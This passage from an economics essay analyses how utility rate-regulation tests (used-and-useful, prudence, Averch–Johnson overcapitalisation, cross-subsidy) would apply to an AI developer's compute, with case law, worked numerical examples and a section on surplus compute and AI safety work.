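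The used-and-useful test addresses idle capacity. It would miss the developer in the Averch–Johnson model, because that developer uses all its compute but has too much of it per researcher. To challenge that, a commission would have to show in a prudence review that the developer should have hired more researchers instead of buying so much compute, which would take a good deal of technical knowledge.

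### How courts came to allow both tests

The used-and-useful test once had constitutional force. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court held that a regulated company was entitled to a fair return on the present value of the property it employed for the public. In *Jersey Central Power & Light Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit explained that the test followed from this because courts treated regulation as a taking of property for public use, and a plant the public did not use had not been taken.

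In theory, the fair-value rule imitated a competitive market. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), a good investment earned more than its cost justified and a canceled plant earned nothing. But commissions struggled to determine what a plant was worth. Power plants were rarely sold, so they had no market price. A commission could not value a plant by its income either, because that income depended on the prices the commission was about to set. Most cases became arguments about what it would cost to rebuild the plant.

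Justice Louis Brandeis proposed an alternative in 1923. He argued that investors provide the public with prudently invested money, not particular buildings and machines. The company should therefore recover what it had actually spent, even on plant that turned out to be useless, but give up the chance of a higher return when an investment went well. *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* (Burns et al., 1985) traces the idea to the Massachusetts commission, which used it as early as 1914. Since the Hope case in 1944, the Constitution has required neither approach.

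The Jersey Central case concerned an electric utility that had spent $397 million on a nuclear plant at Forked River, New Jersey, before abandoning it in 1980. All the parties agreed that the investment had been prudent. Without holding a hearing, FERC let the company collect the money over 15 years but refused any return on the unpaid balance. The company said that it had paid no dividend on its common stock for four years and could not borrow long-term. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to FERC because the Hope ruling required the agency to consider whether the overall result let the company raise capital. The court also described used-and-useful as one of several tools that a commission may use or leave aside.

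In a concurring opinion, Judge Kenneth Starr argued that each test is unfair on its own. In his view, the used-and-useful test favors customers, while the prudence test favors investors by protecting them from risks that other businesses bear, such as traffic falling just after an airline buys planes. Both groups had stood to gain from Forked River, so he thought they should presumptively share the loss.

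The Duquesne case reached the U.S. Supreme Court two years later. Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power had joined a plan in 1967 to build seven nuclear units, and in 1980 the partners canceled four of them. Pennsylvania's commission found that every decision had been prudent, including the cancellation, and let Duquesne Light recover about $35 million and Pennsylvania Power about $10 million over ten years. But a new state law barred charges for any electric plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public", and Pennsylvania's highest court applied the law to the canceled units.

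The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. As in the Hope case, it judged the overall result and not each step in the calculation. For Duquesne Light, the canceled units came to 1.9% of a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion, and excluding them cut its yearly revenue by 0.4%. (By then Pennsylvania's legislature had already changed its mind. In 1985 it let the commission allow recovery for canceled plants again, too late to help the two companies.)

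The Court also said that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but got no gain from good ones. That limit could matter for AI chips. Rents for older accelerators rose in 2026, and a commission that kept those chips at original cost while they gained value, then cut them to market value when rents fell, would be doing roughly what the Court described.

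A commission could avoid this by always using market value. That would be easier for chips than it was for power plants, because unregulated companies already rent out accelerators at published prices. The Court noted in Duquesne that a wholesale electricity market might make the fair-value rule practical again for the same reason. But under market valuation, investors would bear the full risk of obsolescence and want a much higher return.

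Obsolescence could also affect a far larger share of a developer's capital than the cancellations affected at Duquesne Light. In the earlier example of a chip fleet with a $100 billion rate base, chips at least three years old account for $20 billion. If a new generation made those chips useless and the commission excluded them, the developer would lose a fifth of its rate base at once, equal to ten years of its $2 billion annual margin. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two other justices in Duquesne, wrote that a court may have to count all prudent investment when it judges whether the overall return is fair. On that view, the developer would have a strong case that its return was unfair.

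### A cluster retired after three years

Commissions have found several ways to divide the cost that fall between full recovery and complete exclusion. Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $10 billion and retires it after three years of a five-year official life, because newer chips do the work for less. Customers have repaid $6 billion, leaving $4 billion, or 40%. The table assumes that the old chips have no resale value and ignores taxes. The second row assumes that debt at 5% interest funded half of the cluster.

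| What the commission allows ($ billion) | Customers still pay | Value to investors at retirement | Investors' loss | Yearly return over the cluster's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery over two years with a 10% return | 4.60 | 4.11 | None | 10.0% |
| Recovery over two years, with interest on the debt only | 4.15 | 3.70 | 0.30 | 8.7% |
| Recovery over two years without a return | 4.00 | 3.57 | 0.43 | 8.3% |
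| Recovery over ten years without a return | 4.00 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 5.9% |
| Half excluded, the rest over two years with a 10% return | 2.30 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 2.8% |
| Complete exclusion | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | −8.4% |

Jersey Central asked for something like the second row. It wanted to cover the cost of its debt and preferred stock, and it gave up any return for its common shareholders. FERC had recently offered similar terms to gas pipelines, reasoning that a company should get its money back from a failed project but not profit from it.

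Pennsylvania often let utilities recover a cost without earning a return on it. It did this for the contaminated reactor at Three Mile Island and for feasibility studies that didn't lead to a project. When Philadelphia Electric had more generating capacity than it needed, the company lost its return on the surplus but could still charge customers for the depreciation. The third row of the table shows what this treatment would mean for a chip.

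Complete exclusion is much harsher. Baumol and Sidak point out in *The Pig in the Python Revisited* that it denies the company both a return on its capital and the return of the capital itself.

Losing the return is a mild penalty for short-lived chips. The margin the developer earns over three years is worth $0.53 billion when the cluster is retired, which more than covers the $0.43 billion loss in the third row. Investors still make slightly more than their 8% cost of capital. A building retired with 40% of its cost unrecovered would have 16 years left on a 40-year schedule. If customers repaid $4 billion over those 16 years without a return, investors would lose $1.79 billion.

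If the commission denies a return, a longer repayment period increases investors' loss. Using the ten-year period from the Duquesne case would triple that loss, and customers would still be paying for the cluster 13 years after the developer bought it. If the unpaid balance earned 10%, however, a longer period would add to investors' margin. Someone negotiating for customers should therefore ask for a long period only after the commission has ruled out a return.

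The developer might also be able to sell the chips. In the earlier example where new chips get 30% cheaper each year, a three-year-old chip is worth about 22% of its purchase price. A sale at that value would bring in $2.2 billion and leave $1.8 billion in dispute. A commission should therefore require the developer to look for a buyer before it asks customers to cover any of the loss.

### The nuclear disallowances of the 1980s

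The largest American experiment with these tests involved nuclear power. Utilities began many reactors in the 1970s, when they expected oil to stay expensive and electricity demand to grow quickly. They did not finish some of them until the late 1980s. By then the forecasts had proved wrong and many of the plants had cost far more than planned. Commissions let the utilities recover only part of the cost. Guthrie puts the total disallowed at about $19 billion and notes that utilities then canceled many other planned plants.

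The lesson utilities drew is less clear. Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, examined whether commissions had acted opportunistically by waiting until the money was spent and then refusing to let utilities recover it from customers. They studied investment by 132 electric utilities from 1970 to 1991, including utilities that had no disallowance themselves but were regulated by the same commission as one that did.

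The comparison works because different beliefs about the disallowance would have led to different investment decisions. If utilities thought their commission had changed the rules, all the companies in the state would have cut investment. If they had expected this kind of review all along, none would have. If they saw the disallowance as a penalty for one company's poor decisions, only that company would have.

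Utilities that suffered a disallowance reduced their investment. Others in the same state reduced theirs only if they also operated nuclear plants. Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of opportunism by regulators, and Guthrie interprets their results to mean that utilities saw the disallowances as a response to imprudent spending. The reaction of the other nuclear operators complicates this interpretation a little, since they had not been found at fault. They may have concluded that nuclear projects had become risky. Fear of further disallowances may not explain the whole drop, because a company that had just finished a huge reactor may also have had less left to build.

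The study suggests that a commission can refuse to pay for a bad project without frightening every company it regulates. This would help an AI commission less if it oversaw a single developer with a monopoly charter, because the company that lost money would also be the only one that could build the next cluster.

### Why the fear of disallowance reduces investment

In theory, the worry arises because a company cannot undo an investment. Before a developer buys chips, the commission has to promise prices high enough to cover their cost. Once the chips are in place, the developer will keep running them as long as prices cover electricity and staff. A commission that cares more about customers than investors may be tempted to cut prices to that level. If the developer expects this, it will buy too few chips.

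Spiegel and Wilkie (1996) treat this result as well known by the 1990s and cite a 1989 book by Daniel Spulber. Besanko and Spulber (1992), in *Sequential Equilibrium Investment by a Regulated Firm*, showed that underinvestment is less severe when the company knows things that the regulator doesn't. In their model, the regulator sets prices after seeing how much the company has invested, which reveals some of the company's private information. The regulator's best response is a schedule in which the rate of return varies with the amount invested, and it could credibly commit to this schedule beforehand. An AI developer knows far more than any commission about what its next model might do, so underinvestment could be milder than in a model where both sides know everything.

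A company can also protect itself by threatening to stop investing. In Gilbert and Newbery (1994), *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, a utility and its regulator deal with each other repeatedly while demand varies at random. The regulator is always tempted to underpay for past investment, but it also wants the utility to build when demand grows. If the future matters enough to both, the utility builds efficiently and the regulator pays. Gilbert and Newbery found that this arrangement holds up in more circumstances when the regulator has a constitutional commitment to pay an adequate return on prudent investment than when it has no such commitment or controls only the price.

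Guthrie explains that a legal limit helps because a regulator that must keep paying for the capital in use has less to gain from breaking its word. But he adds that if the regulator had to pay for everything, needed or not, it would lose its means of punishing a company that invested badly. A promise to pay for prudent capacity that customers use is therefore better than an unconditional promise.

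Short chip lives make the commission's promise to cover the company's full costs easier to believe. Bouvard and Jullien (2025), in *Price cap regulation with limited commitment*, modeled a regulator that cares only about consumers and has one chance to revise a price cap. It can keep the price at the full long-run cost of service, or cut it to the running cost, after which the company will never invest again. Cutting the price is attractive if the equipment is durable, because customers get cheap service for decades. If the equipment depreciates fast enough, that benefit ends too soon, and the regulator does better to keep the price at full cost.

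With the straight-line demand curve that they assume, their formulas imply that the regulator will cut the price of a company that serves all its demand if

φ × ε > δ² / (r(r + 2δ))

Here φ is the share of the price that pays for capital, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. If capital accounts for 60% of the price and ε is 1, the left side is 0.6. The right side is 0.06 for equipment that loses 2.5% of its value a year, like a power line, so the regulator cuts the price. For chips that lose 20% a year, the right side is 1.04, so the regulator leaves the price alone. With these numbers, the regulator is no longer tempted to cut the price once depreciation passes about 13% a year.

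This protection covers only chips that customers still need. Customers lose nothing when a commission stops paying for obsolete chips, so only the developer's threat to withhold new purchases restrains the commission there. Guthrie argues that this threat is stronger when equipment depreciates quickly, since the company must soon invest again anyway. Neither protection applies to data center buildings, so a developer would have good reason to want firmer promises for them.

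A used-and-useful test can make a company delay investment even when the regulator applies it honestly. In a simple model from Guthrie, a company can invest now or wait a year to learn whether demand is high or low. Suppose the investment costs $100 and never wears out, the cost of capital is 8%, and low demand brings in $8 in the first year. If the regulator will put the full $100 in the rate base whatever happens, the company invests now as long as it expects at least $8 in that year. If the regulator will recognize only $60 when demand is low, the company invests now only if it expects at least about $26.50 in that year.

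Companies in this position also choose different projects. Guthrie notes that American utilities moved from large reactors to smaller gas plants, which they could plan and build faster, although better gas technology was part of the reason. A developer worried about exclusion would probably favor smaller sites and standard chips, which are easier to resell than custom ones. It might also rent more of its compute, although a return on owned chips would encourage it to buy.

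### How exclusion works against the Averch–Johnson effect

In the earlier example with five-year chips, the Averch–Johnson developer loses 8 cents a year on its last dollar of chips. It buys those chips anyway because they raise the amount it may collect by 30 cents, just enough to justify the purchase. If there were a 10% chance that the commission would exclude that dollar, the expected increase would fall by 3 cents, which is worth 2.4 cents to the developer. The purchase would no longer be worthwhile, so the developer would buy fewer chips. The last chips bought are also the most likely to sit idle, so the used-and-useful test weakens the incentive to overbuild for the purchases that depend on it.

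The same risk can easily outweigh the reward. Suppose a $100 chip might be retired after three years, in which case the developer would lose the remaining $40. The present value of that loss is about $32. With a 10% allowed return, two points above the developer's cost of capital, the margin has a present value of $5.04 if the chip stays in the rate base for all five years. A 15% chance of losing the $40 would therefore cancel the reward, and at any higher chance the developer would prefer not to buy the chip. A regulated developer could then underbuild even though its allowed return exceeded its cost of capital.

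A commission could raise the allowed return to compensate. With a 25% chance of the loss, investors would need an allowed return of 11.3% to earn 8% on average. In a footnote to Duquesne, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that Pennsylvania's commission made this kind of adjustment for plants that would never be useful. At oral argument, one justice had suggested the same bargain, in which a utility earns more but loses its money if a plant turns out not to be useful. The footnote set off a debate among specialists. *Shedding Light on Duquesne* (Cudahy, 1991) replies to an article about it by the economists Lawrence Kolbe and William Tye.

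The extra 3.3 points only offset an expected loss. The cost of capital itself would rise if regulators tended to exclude clusters when the stock market was falling. That seems likely for AI, since a slump in demand would both leave clusters idle and hurt the rest of the market. Investors can spread this risk more easily than customers, which is an argument for having investors bear some of it, but they will demand a higher return for doing so.

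A higher allowed return would apply to every chip, including those with almost no risk of exclusion, so the developer would overbuild capacity it considered safe and underbuild capacity it considered risky. For example, it might buy too many chips for established customers and too few for an uncertain new product.

### What would count as "used" in a cluster

Under Pennsylvania's 1982 law, electric plant counted as used and useful only if it was "presently providing actual utility service to the customers". A power plant either delivers electricity or doesn't, although a commission still has to decide how much capacity is too much. But a computing cluster does several kinds of work, and only some of it is for customers.

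Suppose a developer owns 100,000 accelerators, which cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. Customers use 45,000 on average and 60,000 at the busiest times. The developer keeps another 9,000 in reserve, uses 20,000 to train its next model and 6,000 for research, and has 5,000 in storage because it doesn't yet have the electricity to run them. Training and research run around the clock.

| Meaning of "used" | Chips that count | Cost left out, $ billion |
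|---|---|---|
| Switched on | 95,000 | 0.15 |
| Busy, on average | 71,000 | 0.87 |
| Needed for customers' peak demand and a reserve | 69,000 | 0.93 |
| Needed for customers, training or research | 95,000 | 0.15 |
| Serving customers now, on average | 45,000 | 1.65 |

The fact that a chip is switched on is little evidence that it is useful. Counting busy chips would give a commission a more useful number, but the developer could raise it by giving the chips unimportant work. That count also penalizes the developer for keeping chips free for a surge in demand. The second and third rows have almost the same total but cover different chips. The count of busy chips excludes reserve and peak-hour capacity, while the count of chips that customers need excludes those used for training and research.

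Need is the best standard for the chips that serve customers. It is also closest to the traditional question of whether a plant's size and capacity are "in part, excessive", which Baumol and Sidak quote from a 1923 Supreme Court case. A commission could measure peak demand over the previous few months and add a fixed reserve. Since the chips seldom fail, the reserve would mainly cover sudden demand. A developer that can pause a training run could use its training chips as the reserve, and the separate 9,000 chips would then be surplus.

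Training chips would fail Pennsylvania's definition because customers can't use a model until it has been trained. The chips resemble a plant under construction more than idle capacity. If the commission treated the finished model as a capital asset, it could postpone the test until the model was ready and then ask whether customers were using it. A $4 billion training run that produced an unusable model would be equivalent to Forked River. The developer would argue that it had followed the best evidence available, and investors and customers would have to share the cost in one of the ways listed in the earlier table.

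Research is harder to judge by its results, since most experiments are supposed to be risky. Pennsylvania's treatment of abandoned feasibility studies is a reasonable precedent. Customers repay prudent spending, but the company earns no return on it. A stingy rule could reduce research. Guthrie cites a study of American electric utilities in 1975 and 1983 that found higher research spending where utilities could add it to the rate base. A used-and-useful test would be a crude way to slow AI research, though someone who thinks it is moving too fast might consider this effect an argument for a stingy rule.

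A chip may still be useful after a better one comes out, because customers benefit as long as keeping it costs less than replacing it. In the example with prices falling 30% a year, a three-year-old chip has a book value of $40 and an economic value of about $22. Excluding the whole $40 from the rate base would punish the developer for keeping a chip that still benefits customers. The commission could instead leave $22 in the rate base and let the developer recover the other $18 without earning a return on it.

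A prudence review of the same chip would judge the purchase by what the developer could have known when it bought the chip. In 2025 most of the industry expected rents for the H100 to fall, and a developer that bought few H100s for that reason acted reasonably, even though rents then rose. A developer that bought a huge number because it expected rents to rise might have been right by luck. The commission would need to see managers' forecasts from the time, so it should require the developer to file them with each large purchase. Approving purchases in advance would settle much of the question of prudence.

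### A rate case compared with the life of a chip

American commissions designed their procedures for assets that last decades. According to figures Guthrie cites, 96 reviews of electric rates between 1980 and 1984 took an average of 261 days from the company's request to the commission's decision. That is less than 2% of the life of a 40-year building but 14% of the life of a five-year chip. If new chips get 30% cheaper each year, the price of replacing a $100 chip falls to about $77 during an average case.

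Appeals take much longer. Jersey Central filed its request in March 1982, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit, which had withdrawn two earlier decisions in the case, finally ordered a hearing. A developer that bought chips with a five-year life on the day of the filing would have written off nearly all of their cost by then. Duquesne Light waited six years between the commission's order and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision.

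The delay weakens the used-and-useful test. Suppose a commission includes a new cluster in the rate base, the developer files its next request three years later, and that case takes 261 days. By the time the commission can exclude the cluster, customers have repaid 74% of its cost, even if the chips have been idle since the first month. American commissions generally cannot take back money a company collected under lawful rates, so investors can lose at most the remaining 26%.

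A cluster bought just after a decision has the opposite problem. If the developer retires it after three years, it never enters the rate base, and investors bear any loss even if the purchase was prudent. Who pays would then depend more on when the developer bought the chips than on whether they were useful.

A commission could avoid both results by using a formula instead of a hearing to decide which chips count as used. Each quarter, the developer would report its peak demand, and chips beyond that demand and the agreed reserve would stop earning a return until customers needed them. The commission would set the formula before the developer bought anything, so investors could estimate their risk. It could hold full hearings only for disputes over prudence and for losses large enough to threaten the developer's ability to raise money.

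## What surplus compute would be used for, and how the build-out compares with today's

An AI developer can always use extra accelerators to train a larger model, run more AI agents on research, or cut its prices and answer more queries. Once it owns the chips, these uses cost little more than the electricity. By contrast, an electric utility's surplus generating capacity mostly sits idle.

The surplus could be large. In the earlier example with five-year chips, the regulated developer owns $274 billion of chips, although it could produce the same output with $232 billion of chips and more researchers. The extra $42 billion would buy 1.4 million accelerators at $30,000 each. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000, so the extra chips could handle more than 80 training runs of that size at once.

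To fill spare chips with queries, a developer needs customers to buy more when prices fall, and recent evidence suggests they do. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the number of tokens customers paid for rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%. The lower price probably doesn't explain all the growth, since use was already rising quickly and the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models.

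Elizabeth Bailey's work on pricing under a capped return suggests that queries at busy hours would get cheaper. In a 1972 article, she studied a company whose customers use more at some hours than at others. Serving one more customer takes more equipment at a busy hour but not at a quiet one. The cap makes the company act as if equipment were cheaper than it is, so it lowers its busy-hour price and leaves its quiet-hour price unchanged.

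Suppose a million tokens at a busy hour cost a developer $2.80 in chips and $1 in electricity. At the discount in the five-year chip example, the developer would set its price as if the chips cost $2.00, so the total cost it uses to set the price would fall by 21%, from $3.80 to $3.00. It would then need more chips for the busy hours, and those chips would be available for training and research at night.

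### Selling at a loss in other markets

A developer could also use spare chips to enter new businesses. Averch and Johnson argued in 1962 that a regulated firm may enter another regulated market and stay there at a long-run loss. The equipment it uses there enlarges its rate base, which lets it keep more of what it earns in its original market. The firm may drive out competitors that could supply the new market more cheaply.

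Their example was the telephone and telegraph industry. AT&T dominated long-distance calling but competed with Western Union to supply private lines, which connect a customer's own offices. A 1965 study for the Federal Communications Commission found that AT&T earned about 10% on ordinary long-distance calls and only 0.3% on Telpak, its bulk discount for private lines. AT&T disputed how the study divided the cost of equipment that both services used.

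Grawe (1983), in *Intra-Firm Subsidization and Regulation*, calls Averch and Johnson's claim an unproven conjecture and supplies a proof. In one of his numerical examples, a monopolist makes a profit of 32 without regulation, and 30 when a regulator limits its revenue to 2.5 times its costs. Entering a competitive market where it can at best break even raises its total profit to about 31.4. It does best by selling its last units there for less than they cost. These losses increase its total profit immediately, because they let it earn more in the monopoly market. Grawe distinguishes this from predatory pricing, in which a company accepts losses now to drive out rivals and profit later.

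Nobody appears to have applied this result to an AI developer, so the following example is an inference. In the five-year chip example, a dollar of chips costs 28 cents a year and lets the developer collect 30 cents. Suppose the developer can also rent chips to outside companies for 25 cents a year per dollar of chips. An ordinary company would refuse to rent them out at a 3-cent loss. The regulated developer is still allowed to collect 30 cents, so it can make up the other 5 cents by charging more for its own AI service.

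| $ billion, except the last row | No rental business | Rents chips out at 25 cents | Rents chips out at 28 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for its own AI service | 274 | 140 | 100 |
| Chips it rents to others | 0 | 211 | 600 |
| Yearly loss on rentals | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Total yearly profit | 5.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Price of its AI service, compared with an unregulated monopolist's | 15% below | 6% below | The same |

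In the middle column, the developer owns 28% more chips but uses about half as many for its own customers, who pay higher prices. In the last column, it rents out chips at cost and recovers all the monopoly profit that the cap was supposed to take away. The last column is an upper limit, because rental prices would fall long before anyone added $600 billion of chips to the market. But the developer would rent out its first chips for as little as 20 cents, so it could take business from a rival whose costs were only 22 cents.

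The rental business also makes the developer look more efficient. In the middle column, it uses 12% too many chips per researcher in its own AI service, instead of 40%. Grawe finds the same tendency, because capital in the second market also helps raise the cap. A commission that checked only the mix of inputs in the main business would see an improvement while total compute grew.

A commission could stop this by keeping the rental chips in a separate rate base or by barring the developer from other markets. Grawe expects such rules to be hard to enforce when one technology produces both services. He writes that regulators would surely object to including a Nebraska wheat farm in AT&T's telephone rates, but would find it harder to object if AT&T discovered a process that produced wheat and telephone service together. An AI cluster is close to the second case, since the same chips can be used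 in a single day to answer a customer's question, design a drug for the developer's own laboratory and train the next model.

The commission could instead cap the developer's profit at a fixed dollar amount, so that neither extra chips nor losses in other markets would raise it. Grawe notes that this removes the reason to enter other markets, but that a firm already earning the maximum has many equally profitable choices and little reason to pick an efficient one.

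### Keeping chips busy to pass a test

Some surplus chips might do work that nobody wanted. Suppose a commission excludes idle accelerators from the rate base, and a developer has a year-old chip that cost $30,000, of which customers still owe $24,000. Running it costs perhaps 40 cents an hour, which is Zeoli's estimate for an older A100, or about $14,000 over the remaining four years. Customers would normally pay that bill, but even if investors had to, they would rather run the chip than lose the $24,000.

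Regulated electric companies have done something similar by running coal plants at a loss, but a coal plant can only make electricity. The developer would have to give its chips a task, and the easiest tasks to expand are training experiments and AI research agents. These need no customers, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an experiment was worth running. A rule meant to discourage idle capacity could therefore speed up AI research. This is also an inference, but it assumes only that the developer would rather have $24,000 than nothing.

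A regulator would remove most of this incentive by testing whether customers need the chips, or by letting the developer switch off surplus chips and recover their cost without a return.

### What surplus compute would mean for safety

Economists don't seem to have studied how a regulated return would affect AI safety work, but the theory implies that developers would prefer safety methods that use a lot of compute, such as running millions of simulated attacks on a model or having AI systems check each other's work. A developer would earn a margin worth about $5 million on $100 million of chips for safety research, but no margin on the same amount spent on safety researchers.

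Some of this would be useful, but people still have to decide what the tests should measure and whether to believe the results. In the five-year chip example, the developer would spend up to $1.4 million on chips to replace an employee who costs $1 million. A safety team staffed this way could produce far more test results than its people could interpret. The commission could also let prudent spending on safety salaries earn a return, but the developer would then try to classify as many employees as possible as safety staff.

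Surplus compute could help a safety team that doesn't have enough. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. During a shortage, a company can't use the chips it gives a safety team to serve paying customers. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour per chip, setting aside 10,000 H100s would cost the company $24 million a month in lost revenue. If the chips were surplus, it would lose almost nothing by lending them to the team.

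The developer could use spare chips just as easily for other research, however, and would have a financial reason to favor research that makes models more capable. A better model attracts customers and helps justify the next cluster, while a safety test may delay both. Without a rule about how the developer uses its chips, surplus compute would probably advance capabilities more than safety. The commission could require the developer to reserve a fixed share for testing and give outside evaluators access to it.

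A regulated return could also make it cheaper to pause. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Leaving a $10 billion training cluster idle for 90 days would cost an unregulated developer about $690 million in depreciation and capital costs. A regulated developer would collect about $740 million from customers over the same period, provided the cluster stayed in the rate base. The commission could exclude the cluster if it counted only chips in use, so it would need to treat a safety pause as a legitimate use.

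### What companies are building without a regulated return

Even without a regulated return on capital, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, finds that the four companies other than SpaceX spent more than $210 billion that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

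Future commitments are larger still. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Bloomberg's count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It includes $1.3 trillion of leases that haven't started, some of them for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Some of the money is for things other than data centers, such as content deals and Meta's consumer hardware. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also reached roughly $3 trillion by counting the off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

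None of these companies earns a regulated return on its data centers, so the Averch–Johnson effect can't explain the spending. There are signs of both shortage and surplus, so it is hard to tell whether they are building more than customers will use.

Amazon's cloud business had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and allocated part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Customers of Amazon and other providers also reported trouble getting ordinary servers on demand. Microsoft has turned away customers for lack of room and plans to triple its capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032, according to The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026). Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries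 from suppliers.

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In early December, brokers said that some AI startups were quietly looking for other users for servers they had committed to rent (The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic handed back chips and that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips by almost 30%. He adds that new limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad may free up more capacity.

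GPU rents haven't collapsed, though. In the last week of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 at $10.85. Rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose. The evidence fits a market in which the biggest cloud companies have no spare capacity while some of their customers have rented more than they need. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) similarly reports that analysts are trimming their forecasts for the build-out, while companies that rent out chips say they have customers lined up for years.

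### Why rivals build early

Companies that fear a shortage of capacity order it before they need it. If every customer orders extra, the orders make the shortage worse, and some of the capacity later turns out to be unnecessary. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the present build-out to the early years of the company's cloud business, when Amazon invested for years before demand caught up.

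The same thing happens with electricity. *Boom or bust* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2025) quotes a former Google engineering director who said there were five to ten times as many requests for grid connections as data centers under construction. Developers apply to several utilities at once while they bargain with states over tax breaks. In April 2026, companies were building only a third of the more than 240 gigawatts of data centers they had announced, according to ITIF's *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid*. Announced capacity is therefore a poor measure of overbuilding.

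Rivalry is the other main motive. The analyst Brent Thill told Fortune (2026) that the large companies were "in a game of leapfrog". VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI. Amodei wants Congress to make the limits binding because he doesn't think voluntary ones would cover everyone. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", since large companies could afford to comply and startups could not. Amodei's position is at least consistent with a race in which no company wants to slow down alone.

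A standard economic model of contests, associated with Gordon Tullock, shows how a race increases spending. Suppose n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium they spend

V × (n − 1)/n

In the five-year chip example, an unregulated monopoly makes $14 billion a year, which is worth $175 billion if it lasts forever. Four companies competing to become that monopoly would spend $131 billion on the contest. If the winner faced a 10% cap on its return, its profit would be $5.5 billion a year, worth $69 billion, and the four would spend $51 billion. A cap could therefore reduce spending even before anyone had won the contest, as long as the companies believed the cap would last.

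### Rivals, regulated rivals and a chartered monopoly

Unregulated rivals each need a cluster to train their own models, even if the models are much alike. If training a leading model takes $20 billion of chips, four rivals would own $80 billion of training chips between them. A chartered monopolist that overbuilt by 40%, compared with the cheapest way to produce its output, would own $28 billion, about a third as much as the four rivals.

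Price competition also adds compute. The table extends the five-year chip example to companies that sell at or below cost, but leaves out the duplicated training clusters.

| | Chips, $ billion | Chips per researcher above the cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated monopolist | 100 | 0% |
| Chartered monopolist with a 10% allowed return | 274 | 40% |
| Rivals selling at cost | 305 | 0% |
| Rivals selling for 10% less than cost | 517 | 0% |

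The rivals use the cheapest mix of inputs, but they need more chips because their low prices attract more customers. The last row is probably closest to today's market, since investors are covering OpenAI's losses, which exceed its revenue. As before, the formula's price-sensitive demand exaggerates the gaps between the rows.

Regulating several competing developers would be less predictable than regulating one. If customers could switch freely and each company bore its own losses, the cap would seldom bind, and its main effect would be to reduce the profit from winning. But if the commission also fixed prices high enough to cover everyone's costs, the companies would compete on quality instead. Before 1978, when the government controlled fares, American airlines competed by adding flights, and planes often flew little more than half full. AI developers in the same position would compete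 by training larger models, and each could add its own cluster to its rate base. Customers would pay for both the duplicated clusters and the Averch–Johnson bias, so this arrangement is the most likely of the three to produce more compute than today's race.

A chartered monopolist would probably build less than today's rivals if several conditions hold, one of which is that the commission keeps it out of other markets. If it ran the loss-making rental business described above, it would own $351 billion of chips, more than rivals selling at cost would own.

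Another is the cost of capital. Ma (2026) asks in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether enough capital exists to finance everyone's plans. A monopolist whose customers had to cover its costs could raise money more cheaply than companies that might lose the race. If investors required a 12% return from the rivals and 8% from the monopolist, rivals selling at cost would own $204 billion of chips, compared with the monopolist's $274 billion. To build more than the monopolist, the rivals would need to duplicate each other's clusters or keep selling below cost.

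A national charter also wouldn't remove foreign competitors. ITIF, a technology policy institute, opposes a moratorium on American data centers partly because it expects China to race ahead. A government with the same worry could tell its commission to approve every cluster the monopolist proposed, and the monopolist would then be racing foreign developers while earning a guaranteed return.
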